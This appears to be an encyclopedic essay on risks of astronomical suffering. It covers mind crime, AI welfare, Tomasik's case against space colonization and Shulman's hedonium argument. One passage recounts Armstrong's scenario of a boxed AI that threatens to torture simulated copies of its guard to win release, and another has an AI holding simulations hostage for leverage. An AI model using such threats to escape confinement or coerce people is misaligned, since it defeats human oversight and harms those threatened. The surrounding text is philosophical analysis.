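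In Bostrom's main example, an AI creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology. It exposes them to various stimuli and destroys them once it has learned enough, much as scientists do with lab rats. Bostrom wrote that this might be equivalent to genocide, possibly with orders of magnitude more victims than any in history. He did not think creating conscious simulations was always wrong, since much would depend on what their lives were like.

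An AI could also use simulated people as hostages, threatening to mistreat them unless somebody outside does what it wants, or promising to reward them if that person cooperates. This gives the AI leverage only over people who care what happens to the simulations. But it could also simulate the outsider's own situation many times, so that the outsider cannot rule out being one of the simulations. Stuart Armstrong described such a case on LessWrong in 2010, in which an AI confined to a computer threatens to torture millions of copies of its guard. If there are a million copies with the same experiences as the original, a guard who thinks they are equally likely to be the original or any given copy will put the chance of being the original at about one in a million. But the AI gains nothing by threatening a guard who will never give in, and it may be bluffing.

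The hostage case is worse in one respect than the research case, where the AI has no particular interest in causing pain. An AI making threats has a reason to make the suffering as terrible as its target can imagine.

Early readers disagreed about how much mind crime mattered. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2014 summary for the IEET, considered it less important than the other two failures. A participant in *Superintelligence 12*, a session of LessWrong's reading group on the book, argued that it did not belong with them, because a malignant failure is supposed to end humanity's chances and so can happen only once, whereas an AI could commit mind crime repeatedly while humans carried on as before. This is a fair point about Bostrom's categories, but a repeatable disaster can still be very bad.

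The scale of the disaster depends heavily on whether one counts deaths or suffering. Suppose that an AI runs a trillion conscious models for one minute each. Ending them would cause about ten times as many deaths as there have been people. But the models would have only about two million years of experience between them, less than a millionth of the total for all humans so far, assuming an average lifespan of thirty years. For mind crime to be an s-risk, the AI would have to run its models for much longer or in much larger numbers. Bostrom estimated that computers across the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If one trillionth of that capacity went to suffering simulations, they would produce about a million times as much experience in one second as all of human history.

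### What could suffer in a computation

Yudkowsky's 2008 post was mostly about killing simulated people, and some readers doubted that a painless deletion would be wrong. One asked why it would be cruel to delete a model that would otherwise never have existed. Another replied by asking whether parents may painlessly kill their child for the same reason. A later commenter thought mistreatment was the bigger problem, since an AI might simulate Yudkowsky on fire to learn how he would react.

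A test for persons could also miss other beings that suffer. Phil Goetz complained on Arbital that Yudkowsky switched between "sentient", which covers at least all mammals, and "sapient", which means intelligent. A test that protects only humanlike minds may permit simulating a dog in pain. Tomasik's "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger computation that suffer, might be simpler still. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's most efficient subsystem for a job like allocating memory might be conscious. He considered the deaths of such subsystems a less severe catastrophe if they felt neither pleasure nor pain, but one that many people would still want to avoid.

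Bostrom added in a note that common machine-learning techniques might produce experience. He argued that even if this is improbable, there could be so many instances that the risk deserves significant weight. For example, if an AI runs 10¹⁸ subroutines and each has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering, the expected number of sufferers is a trillion. But the chances are not independent if the subroutines are all alike, because then either all of them suffer or none do. The expected trillion then comes from a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁸ sufferers. People who distrust Pascal's mugging, which also relies on a small chance of an enormous outcome, will probably distrust this argument too.

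Others deny that running a program could ever produce a mind. An article in Times Higher Education objects that Bostrom confuses the claim that minds need not be made of neurons with the claim that running the right software is enough for consciousness. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, in which case simulated people will be no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. This seems to be a minority view among specialists. In a 2020 survey cited in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

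### Accepting some mind crime

People who take mind crime seriously may still think that preventing it should not be the top priority. In the 2014 reading group, one commenter discussed an AI that commits mind crime only until it is mature enough to see that its own values forbid it. The commenter called this a qualified success. The harm would be large in absolute terms, but preventing it might not justify even a slight increase in the chance of losing to an unfriendly AI. An AI whose final values permitted mind crime would be worse, because it would never stop.

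Lukas Gloor made a similar suggestion in the June 2017 debate on LessWrong. Another user had proposed that researchers could prevent the worst futures by solving consciousness and telling an AI what suffering is. Gloor replied that avoiding mind crime at all costs might leave too few ways to build a Friendly AI. Some mind crime in the early stages might be "the lesser evil", he wrote, if it helped to get the AI's goals right. Gloor gives special priority to suffering, but he was weighing the suffering of the early simulations against the far greater suffering that an AI with the wrong goals might cause.

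If the early simulations suffer by an amount *m*, and running them reduces the probability of a disaster of size *D* by *p*, then running them is worthwhile when *pD* is greater than *m*. If *m* is the two million years of the earlier example, all of it miserable, and *D* is one second of the supercluster example, *p* only has to be more than about one in a trillion. Gloor's conclusion is therefore easy to reach if mind crime would make the AI safer, but nobody has shown that it would. The same calculation could also be used to excuse almost any atrocity when the stakes are this large.

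On a later page, Yudkowsky argues against tolerating mind crime "temporarily", because a fast computer could do tremendous harm in the meantime. But he also lists some compromises. The programmers could try to make sure any simulated people are happy, and have the AI store them instead of deleting them. They could also ignore the problem until humanity spreads to other stars, on the grounds that the harm before then would be small compared with what is at stake.

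### From mind crime to AI welfare

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mainly concerned with minds that an AI might create while thinking. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers minds that humans would build for economic reasons. The owner of a digital mind can delete it and immediately replace it with a copy of the latest version, and competition would encourage owners to do this often. If current software practices continued, there could be enormous numbers of short lives, even without a superintelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also thought digital minds could be much happier than humans, because their designers would not have to copy the intense pains that evolution gave us.

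The meaning of "mind crime" has widened in the same way. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses the term for the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general.

Safety and good treatment can conflict here too, because developers train AI systems to be useful to people. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) considers what this would mean if the systems were moral patients, beings that matter for their own sake. Training might be like altering somebody's mind for another person's benefit, or more like educating a child. Training also helps create the system, so there may be nobody to wrong when training begins. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses the same conflict and argues that a hypothetical AI agent called Antony has at least a modest probability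 of deserving moral consideration.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes that current AI systems could be moral patients only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Its estimates of future numbers count systems that look like moral patients, because appearances are easier to assess than actual moral status. That makes sense for predicting how society will react, but it would not help much with Yudkowsky's problem. The count could include a chatbot that feels nothing and miss a person simulated inside a predictive model, who might show no outward signs.

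*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) is closer to Yudkowsky's hope of solving only the necessary part of the problem. It recommends checking whether an AI has states that would be good or bad experiences if it were conscious. If it has none, it cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. This check would be enough for people who think only beings with good or bad experiences are moral patients, and it addresses the relevant question for s-risks. But it would not settle whether the AI is a person. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even a system with no experiences could in principle qualify as one.

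*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AI could lead to an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in artificial suffering, because developers can copy these systems and run them at high speed. It adds that the ethical stakes depend partly on how many conscious subjects a single system contains. A developer who had somehow shown that an AI as a whole was not conscious would still need to check the models running inside it, including its models of other AIs.

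## Brian Tomasik's case that space colonization would multiply suffering, 2006 to 2013

In his 2003 estimate of the lives at stake in space colonization, Bostrom assumed that most of those lives would be worth living. Brian Tomasik came to think that a spacefaring civilization would probably cause more suffering than it prevented, even if people with ordinary human values ran it. He developed this view over several years in essays, an interview and posts on Felicifia.

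### The essay website

An English teacher got Tomasik into the habit of writing about philosophy in 2003, when he was in eleventh grade. In June 2006 he sent questions to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose online book *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Tomasik recalls on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, that Pearce replied, "how can I encourage you to get a website?" Pearce soon reserved a domain for him, and Tomasik learned HTML to put his essays online.

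Tomasik had been, by his own description, a very ordinary utilitarian who thought it important to create new happy beings, but during 2006 he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. Pearce's writings influenced him, and so did a friend who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. In 2008 he changed his site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he knew that many people disliked the word, whereas almost everyone favors reducing suffering.

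Tomasik wrote mainly under the name "Alan Dawrst" in these years. He studied computer science at Swarthmore College until 2009 and then worked on ranking algorithms for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He revises his essays constantly, so the current versions mix ideas from different years.

### Insects, hell and laboratory universes

In October 2008 the blog The Hoover Hog published a long interview with Tomasik under his pseudonym, "Alan Dawrst". Much of it was about small probabilities of enormous harm. Tomasik put the chance that insects can suffer at about 20%. He pointed out that about 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any time, so even someone who put the chance at one in a million should expect suffering insects to outnumber humans by a hundred to one.

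Tomasik had applied the same reasoning to religion. He had been an atheist since he was about six, but he became convinced by a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that if there is any chance that unbelievers go to hell forever, the expected suffering from unbelief is infinite and outweighs any finite drawback of believing. He spent about a year looking for a flaw in the argument and then decided to try becoming a Christian. He chose Christianity over Islam partly because he thought it more probable and partly for convenience, and said that evidence for another view could still change his mind. When the interviewer raised Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Mugging", Tomasik answered that if an accurate calculation favored giving the mugger five dollars, one should pay.

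The interviewer also asked whether a few sadistic hobbyists might someday create simulated worlds of endless suffering. Tomasik wasn't sure a computer simulation could be conscious, but he thought simulated hells were a real possibility if it could. He considered deliberate cruelty less likely than indifference. An alien civilization, for example, might create vast numbers of minds for its own purposes and not care what they felt. In most of his later scenarios, suffering is likewise a side effect of something else.

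Tomasik's most extreme example was the creation of new universes in a laboratory, which some physical theories suggest might be possible. On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he argued that the chance of somebody eventually making infinitely many of them is small but too large to ignore. That would mean infinitely many acts of torture, and presumably infinitely many happy lives too. Tomasik expected suffering to dominate because planets with simple animals are probably much more common than planets with intelligent ones, and the smallest and most numerous animals have far more young than can survive.

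Infinite stakes make this argument hard to use. A one-in-a-billion chance of infinite suffering and a one-in-two chance both have an infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk. Tomasik's case against colonization is stronger because it relies on neither infinities nor tiny probabilities.

### The question on Felicifia

In April 2011, the Felicifia user Hedonic Treader (2011) raised the question of colonization directly in *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?* The user cited an estimate that the future could contain 10⁴¹ additional years of life, and asked whether those years would belong to minds designed to be free of suffering or to "10^30-10^40 additional torture victims". Hedonic Treader was troubled by how easily Bostrom and others assumed that life is generally worth living.

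Most replies were more hopeful. Jesper Östman thought fairly happy colonists were far more probable than severely tortured ones. He also suggested that space might already contain astronomical numbers of suffering aliens, in which case even a negative utilitarian could want humans to go out and help them. Another user, DanielLC, argued that people would not build a society that made them miserable, and would not waste scarce energy on keeping wild animals. Ryan Carey expected humans to become more ethical over time.

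Tomasik replied that suffering might be useful for computation, for example in programs that learn from punishment, and that scientists might run conscious simulations. But he set aside the question of whether extinction would be better or worse. He preferred to work on making people's descendants more compassionate if they survived, and was giving money to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League for that reason. He also noted that human survival might reduce suffering on Earth, because humans destroy habitats where wild animals would otherwise live and die.

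That December, Robert Wiblin, later the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked for examples of futures that would contain a lot of suffering. Tomasik answered with a Felicifia post that sketched three. In 2012 and 2013 he expanded the post into *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011), his main statement of the case.

### Wild animals and simulations

The first scenario was the spread of wild animals. Tomasik thinks most wild animals have terrible lives, since most die painfully soon after birth. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, an essay he began in 2009, he feared that people would take such lives to other planets without thinking about the consequences. They might terraform Mars, making it warm and wet enough for plants and animals, or practice directed panspermia, sending microbes to distant planets in the hope that life will take hold there and evolve. Tomasik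 later devoted a separate essay to the subject, *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014).

*Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, a peer-reviewed article from 2022, reached a similar conclusion about panspermia. It argues that benefits to humans cannot justify the mission, because the people who send the microbes will never see what comes of them. It also argues that if sentient animals evolve, their suffering will probably make the result bad overall.

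Tomasik came to doubt that terraforming mattered much. He estimated that it would take at least thousands of years, while human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most. Digital minds also do not need breathable air.

That makes his second scenario, sentient simulations, more important. A civilization with the computing power of many stars might simulate its own ancestors, including those who lived through death camps. It might also simulate evolution on millions of planets to find out what kinds of aliens exist, and each simulation would contain suffering animals. Tomasik later added simulations of war. Some game-playing programs choose a move by sampling many ways the game could continue. An AI preparing for a real conflict might sample battles in the same way, and if accuracy required simulating the soldiers in detail, the simulated soldiers might be conscious. Bostrom's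 concept of "mind crime" includes many of the same cases, but Tomasik also considered simulations that humans would choose to run for science or for fun.

### Suffering subroutines

Carl Shulman gave Tomasik the idea for the third scenario in 2009. An advanced AI might run enormous numbers of subroutines, which are parts of a program that each do one particular job, and some might resemble the processes behind pain in animals closely enough to suffer. Shulman added that a civilization without competitors could avoid this out of kindness. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" for the 2011 post, partly because it alliterated like "sentient simulations".

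A sentient simulation is a deliberate model of an organism, accurate enough to be conscious, whereas a suffering subroutine performs some other task and any suffering is incidental. An AI could therefore cause suffering without simulating anyone.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik defends the idea against a skeptic named Alice. She asks why the working parts of an AI would be anything more than dumb components. He answers with global workspace theory, a scientific theory of consciousness in which many unconscious brain processes work on incoming information at once and compete for attention. The winner's message goes out to the whole brain, which then updates its memories and decides what to do. On this theory, we experience the broadcast as consciousness.

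Tomasik points out that other systems do much the same. Reporters compete to get stories on the news, the biggest stories reach everybody, and people change their behavior in response. He says one should take seriously the possibility that the news is conscious, though he does not insist that it is. A future AI could have parts that are more like people. If its goal were to make progress in physics, it might set up many research teams inside itself and give more computing power to those with the best results. A team might feel small rewards when it made a discovery, or constant discomfort that each discovery briefly relieved. If both designs worked equally well, a humane programmer could choose the pleasant one.

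Shulman commented on the dialogue that subroutines could also be happy, and that he would call them "sentient subroutines" rather than "suffering subroutines". The argument so far does not show that they would experience more suffering than happiness.

It is hard to say what would count as suffering in a simple program. Suppose a program gets a reward of −8 for one action and +5 for another, and so learns to choose the second. If its programmer adds 10 to both rewards, they become 2 and 15, but the program still learns to choose the second action. On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik concludes from this that negative numbers in a program cannot be what makes an experience painful. He compares asking whether such a program is happy or anguished to asking whether a boulder is more like a chair or a table.

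It is also unclear how to count fulfilled and unfulfilled wishes. If twenty programs write to the same part of a disk in turn, the first nineteen lose their work, so one could say that nineteen of the twenty wishes went unfulfilled. But if each program only wanted something to be written there, all twenty wishes were fulfilled. Tomasik admits that he feels little concern for present-day software and does not know how much simple subroutines matter. The worry is strongest for subroutines complex enough to have something like goals and feelings, and it is unclear how many of those an efficient AI would need.

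### Black swans and paperclips

In 2013 Tomasik added a fourth source of suffering, "black swans", meaning possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. He considered it plausible that something unexpected would account for most future suffering. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself favor either side, since an unexpected discovery could also help to prevent suffering. In Tomasik's example, people might learn that some routine physical process involves suffering and find a way to redesign it, which most of them would support if it required few resources. He still expected more harm than good, because people who gain power over how many minds exist usually want more minds.

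Tomasik also asked whether a paperclip maximizer would be an improvement. An AI that covered the galaxy in paperclips would wipe out any wild animals it found there, and paperclips feel nothing. But he argued that an AI clever enough to take over the world would do much more than make paperclips. It would do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures. It would need intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and it might simulate the evolution of aliens it expected to meet. If the AI wasn't generally intelligent, he did not see how it could cause human extinction.

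A paperclip maximizer might therefore cause a great deal of suffering, depending on how much of its thinking requires sentient minds. Tomasik had no estimate of that. Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher and friend of his, expected an uncontrolled AI to cause no suffering in most cases. In *My beliefs*, Stafforini traced the disagreement to Tomasik's view that whether a system suffers depends partly on whether we decide to care about it. Someone who thinks that suffering is a matter of fact, and that factory robots don't suffer, will worry much less about a future shaped by a paperclip maximizer.

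Tomasik was not confident that a future under human control would be better. Humans have more compassion than a paperclip maximizer, but they are more likely to simulate minds like their own. In a table of his beliefs on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

### Would aliens come instead?

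Someone who accepts all this could still want humans to colonize space to keep out somebody worse. Tomasik tested this with a simple calculation that counts only suffering. He gave an empty region of space a value of 0 and a region colonized by aliens −1. A region colonized by humans got −0.5 if human values remained in control, because he assumed for the sake of argument that humans are more compassionate than the average alien.

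If human values were certain to stay in control, humans should colonize whenever the probability *P* that aliens would otherwise come is above 0.5. But human values might not stay in control. Competition could wear them away, or a rogue AI could replace them, and in those cases Tomasik set the value at −1, the same as for aliens. He gave this a probability of 0.5, which he thought might be too low given how often power has changed hands on Earth. The expected value of colonization from Earth is then

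0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75.

Leaving the region alone has an expected value of −*P*. Colonizing is therefore better only if *P* is greater than 0.75.

Tomasik then let the value of colonization by a rogue AI vary. Call it *H*, with *H* at zero or below, and suppose that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to such an AI. Colonizing from Earth is worth 0.5*H* − 0.25, and leaving the region alone is worth *P*(0.5*H* − 0.5). Doubling both sides, colonizing is better if

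*H* − 0.5 > *P*(*H* − 1).

Since *H* − 1 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the condition becomes

*P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1).

| Value of colonization by a rogue AI (*H*) | Colonizing is better if *P* is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.83 |
| −10 | 0.95 |

The threshold rises as the rogue AI gets worse, because humans certainly risk creating one if they colonize space, while if they stay home the risk arises only if aliens come. If the AI would be terrible enough, this difference matters far more than human compassion does.

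Tomasik found it hard to believe that *P* was above 0.75. Nobody has seen any sign of aliens, which may mean that civilizations able to cross space are very rare. In his table of beliefs, he gave a 67% probability to the "Rare Earth" explanation, on which planets like ours are exceptional. Timing matters too. If harm is proportional to the space occupied, aliens who were certain to come but could fill only 60% of the region would have the same effect as a *P* of 0.6.

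The other inputs are much less secure. If *c* is the suffering caused by human-controlled colonization, *Q* is the probability that human values lose control, and the rogue AI stays at −1, then colonizing is better when *P* is greater than *Q* + (1 − *Q*)*c*. With Tomasik's numbers, this threshold is 0.75. An optimist who puts *Q* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.1 gets 0.28, a probability of aliens that many people would accept. A pessimist who thinks humans would be worse than aliens, and puts *Q* at 0.5 and *c* at 1.5, gets 1.25. Colonizing could then never be better, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Tomasik took the pessimistic case seriously because human colonists would be more likely than aliens to create minds whose pain we would recognize. If *c* is negative, meaning that humans would prevent more suffering than they caused, the threshold can fall to zero.

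Tomasik said this sensitivity was a main reason he was unsure whether colonization from Earth would be good or bad. The calculation is most useful against the claim that humans should obviously colonize space before someone worse does. Even if a human-controlled future contained no suffering, a 50% chance of losing control to something as bad as the aliens would leave the threshold at 0.5.

### What the 70 percent refers to

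In March 2013, Tomasik estimated a 75% probability that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduced. The current version of his main essay gives about 70%, and his table of beliefs gives 72%. He describes most of the numbers in the table as quick, intuitive guesses.

He reached the estimate by considering ways colonization might reduce suffering and looking for a counterpart to each that would increase it. For example, Pearce had proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik noted that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life might resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists would probably want to leave it alone. But people already know that animals from Earth can suffer, and sending out capsules of microbes is easier than sending out rescuers. Humans might also persuade or pay alien civilizations to treat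 their simulations better, but they might equally run simulations of their own.

His strongest reason was that a spacefaring civilization could use far more energy than life on a planet, which uses a tiny fraction of its star's output. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilization that captured all of it would have about two billion times as much energy. If each unit of that energy produced a millionth as much suffering as a unit of sunlight does on Earth today, total suffering would still be about 2,000 times what it is now. Tomasik therefore expected colonization to increase suffering even in the unlikely case that every planet within reach had suffering animals and the colonists were determined to save them.

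Readers have sometimes taken Tomasik's 71% estimate that colonization would cause "net suffering" to mean that the future will probably be bad on balance. Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, answered the questions in Tomasik's table without looking at Tomasik's numbers. He put 1% on this one because he thought the question was whether suffering would outweigh happiness. He added that if the question was only whether there would be more suffering than before colonization, his answer would be 99%, which is higher than Tomasik's. He has since said that he no longer endorses either number.

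Tomasik had meant to ask whether colonization would cause more suffering than it prevented, including any suffering that aliens would otherwise cause. He later reworded the question. He also put the chance of a future with more suffering than happiness at slightly under 50%, measuring both as a typical classical utilitarian would. A person can therefore accept his 70% estimate and still think colonization is a good idea, if they give happiness enough weight.

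The estimate also leaves out how large the changes would be. If colonization had a 70% chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30% chance of preventing three, it would reduce suffering on average. The energy argument is a reason to expect that any increase would be larger than any decrease, since new computers could hold far more suffering than natural life does. But someone who thinks aliens are already running computers on that scale would have to weigh the possibility of stopping them.

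### Surviving now and deciding later

The usual answer to this much uncertainty is the "option value" argument that humanity should survive and find out more. People can stop colonizing if they later conclude that it is bad, but extinction would permanently prevent them from doing any good things they might have discovered. This makes survival look attractive even to someone who thinks the future will probably be bad.

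Tomasik replied that this argument assumes future people will do the right thing. If they discovered a huge new source of computing power, he expected most of them to use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He thought that knowing more would not necessarily make them care. He made a similar point about superintelligent AI, noting that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

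How much this weakens the argument depends on how often people would call off colonization that would add suffering. Suppose there is a 70% chance that colonization would add some amount of suffering and a 30% chance that it would prevent the same amount. If people always called it off in the bad cases, survival could only reduce suffering. If they called it off in a fraction *s* of the bad cases, survival would reduce expected suffering only if 0.7(1 − *s*) were less than 0.3, so *s* would have to be above about 57%.

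That is a lot to expect if people are least able or willing to stop in the bad futures. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, makes this its main objection. The inhabitants of a dystopia are unlikely to reflect carefully on whether their civilization should continue. A cruel government could understand that it was causing suffering and not want to stop.

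Tomasik gave option value some weight. He thought waiting and learning more was plausibly efficient in the economist's sense that those who gained from it could compensate those who lost, and he wanted people who worried about suffering to receive some concessions in return. He also saw more value in survival if future people would reflect on their morals and take other views seriously, but he thought it quite likely that someone would seize control without consulting anyone else.

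Tomasik thought that opponents of colonization had very little chance of stopping it, and he recommended working to make the future more humane if colonization happened, for example by spreading concern for wild animals and artificial minds. Shulman posted a long rebuttal on Felicifia in December 2012. He also persuaded Tomasik, who resisted at first, that people trying to reduce suffering should cooperate with those who wanted to settle space.

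## Carl Shulman's challenge: would future suffering outweigh future happiness?

Tomasik's 70% estimate counted only suffering. Most people also care about happiness, so they want to know how much of each the future will contain. Users of Felicifia argued about this so often that in February 2012, in the thread *Should we be optimistic or pessimistic about the future?*, Tomasik called it "the eternal question on this forum". The next month, Shulman gave a reason for optimism that didn't require future people to be especially kind.

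### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman published the argument on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, as *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He began by noting that very little of the Sun's energy goes into nervous systems on Earth. Efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy, or run simpler programs with only the features that matter for pleasure or pain.

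He used "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same for pain. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits him with introducing the first term, which Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence*. If a civilization spent a nontrivial share of a galaxy's resources on either, humans, animals and computers with other jobs would hardly affect the total. For someone who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, the value of colonizing the galaxy would then be roughly

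*E*ₕ*H* − *E*ₔ*D*,

where *E*ₕ and *E*ₔ are the expected amounts of energy that go into hedonium and dolorium, *H* is the pleasure hedonium produces per joule, and *D* is the pain dolorium produces per joule.

Shulman's default expectation was that *H* = *D*. He thought evolution could explain why the worst human pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it, so the pain of injury may well exceed the pleasure of orgasm. The designers of hedonium would have no such reason to limit pleasure. And if pain has to be connected to memory, reflection and decisions to count, so does pleasure, and the connections should require the same amount of energy for both.

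If *H* = *D*, the future is good by this standard as long as more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium. Shulman thought even weak benevolence, or the self-interest of a few people who turned themselves into hedonium, could be enough. Suppose all other computing produces a millionth as much pain per joule as dolorium would, and no pleasure. A civilization could offset that pain by putting about a millionth of its energy into hedonium.

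### Entropy and competition

The equality of *H* and *D* is only a starting presumption, since nobody has built either kind of hardware. Gwern, a commenter, doubted even this, arguing that pleasant states of mind might be rarer and harder to maintain, just as there are far more ways for a body to be dead than healthy. Gwern added that, in practice, horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is not. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, which nerves can detect on the spot, and that designers of artificial minds would not have to copy this.

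Gwern then pointed out that if a mind has accurate information about the world and is pleased only when the world is as it wants, somebody first has to make the world that way. This is true, but hedonium wouldn't need accurate information about anything. The objection matters more to people who think happiness should be about something real. They may see little value in hedonium and still regard dolorium as terrible.

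Hedonic Treader, who had started the 2011 Felicifia thread on colonization, suggested that there might be very little of either hedonium or dolorium, because civilizations that spend energy on pleasure may lose out to those that spend it on growth. Hedonic Treader also thought the two go together, because rivals have a reason to threaten to create dolorium only if powerful hedonists care about it. Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

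If both kinds of hardware are rare, the feelings of ordinary working minds matter after all. In the thread that Hedonic Treader started, Jesper Östman had argued that competition would favor dedicated workaholics over suffering slaves, because the workaholics would get more done. Like Tomasik, he worried most about programs that learn from punishment.

Shulman answered the general point about competition in September 2012, in another post on Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined the Eudaimonians, a civilization that wants to fill space with happy people, and their neighbors the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. An even split of the universe could be half as good as the Eudaimonians getting all of it. However, they would have to keep their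 values throughout an expansion that could take billions of years, and Tomasik doubted that human values would last.

### The rebuttal of December 2012

On December 6, 2012, Tomasik added an introduction to his Felicifia post on bad futures. He argued that work to prevent extinction mostly makes it more likely that competition will push human values aside. Shulman posted his rebuttal two days later, and Tomasik replied the same day.

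Shulman's rebuttal made Tomasik think the future was more likely to be good on balance by the standards of people who mind extreme pain less than he does. But he said that most of Shulman's points did not affect negative utilitarians, or "negative-leaning" ones like himself, who think only enormous amounts of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. He would need thousands of years of happy life to accept one minute of burning at the stake. He thought the expected amounts of future happiness and suffering were much closer than that, probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

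He was more specific in a LessWrong discussion, where he accepted that at ordinary people's exchange rates, expected future happiness exceeds expected suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50. But he called those rates "insane", giving the example of accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, he said, the future was almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation.

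This concession is compatible with his view that the chance of a future with more suffering than happiness is only slightly under 50%, because the factor of 2 to 50 compares averages. Suppose two futures are equally likely and each has 5 units of suffering, but one has 99 units of happiness and the other has 1. Expected happiness is 50, ten times expected suffering, yet there is a 50% chance that suffering will exceed happiness.

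### One ratio, three verdicts

Suppose expected happiness is 10 times expected suffering, measured the way an ordinary person would. A person's exchange rate is how many times more heavily they weigh suffering than the ordinary person does.

| Exchange rate | Happiness | Suffering after weighting | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

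These three people agree about what will happen and disagree only about whether the happiness outweighs the suffering. Better forecasts would matter most to the second person, for whom the balance is −8 if the ratio is 2 and +40 if it is 50. Anywhere in Tomasik's range, the first person should welcome the future and the third should regret it. Shulman's argument about energy also depends on the exchange rate. If *H* = *D*, someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 needs a thousand times as much hedonium as dolorium, and weak benevolence may not produce that.

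Tomasik weighs a stubbed toe about as most people do, but he gives much more weight to torture, suffocation and being eaten alive. If an ordinary person would accept a minute of torture in exchange for two weeks of good life, and Tomasik would require a thousand years, he gives that minute about 26,000 times as much weight. If the ratio of future happiness to suffering is 10, he should consider the future bad if more than about one part in 2,900 of its suffering is this severe. So the important factual question for him is how much torture-level suffering there will be.

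Hedonic Treader tried in 2013 to show that a favorable ratio was realistic. The example was a 10% chance of a technology that safely produces pleasure a tenth as intense as the worst agony. In expectation, 100 seconds of use would offset one second of agony. That seems easy to achieve if people use the technology as often as they now watch television or listen to music. Someone who weighs agony a thousand times more heavily would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, which is much more demanding.

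### Whose exchange rate?

In February 2013, Tomasik explained his position in *Negative-leaning utilitarianism as classical utilitarianism*, a Felicifia post that drew replies from several other utilitarians. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that he would certainly accept a day of torture in exchange for ten happy years, but Tomasik would not accept even ten seconds. If the badness of torture is proportional to how long it lasts, Tomasik's exchange rate between happiness and torture was at least 8,640 times Ord's. Peter Hurford, who ran the forum, thought Tomasik's rate was 20,000 to 200,000 times his own. Tomasik said the amount of happy life he would require in exchange for two minutes of burning at the stake changed from day to day, from perhaps a hundred years when he was feeling brave to more than a million.

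Stafforini used Shulman's point about evolution against Tomasik. If evolution made our worst pains far more intense than our best pleasures, and people are bad at imagining large numbers, then the difference may look infinite when it is only very large. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from familiar pleasures that no pleasure could make up for torture. But evolution may also bias people toward staying alive. Tomasik pointed out that animals seem to want to live even when their lives are miserable, so a person's willingness to suffer for extra years may not show that the years are worth it.

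Ord objected that Tomasik was imposing his own tastes on everyone else, as if Ord had declared mushrooms bad for people because he dislikes them. Tomasik answered that people's preferences are inconsistent. A calm person might agree to be tortured in exchange for happy years, then give up anything during the torture to make it stop. Another user suggested trusting someone who had experienced both. Tomasik liked the idea, though he thought the memory of pain might fade. Shulman had made a similar suggestion to a reader of his blog in 2012, and expected people who had felt both extremes to give less extra weight to pain.

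Tomasik also applied Ord's objection to Ord's own position. David Pearce would not accept a minute of the worst torture in exchange for any amount of happiness. If Ord supports colonizing space, and some of the resulting minds are like Pearce and suffer torture, Ord has imposed a trade on them that they would have refused. This seems right, because any exchange rate between happiness and suffering for a whole civilization will override some people's judgments about their own lives.

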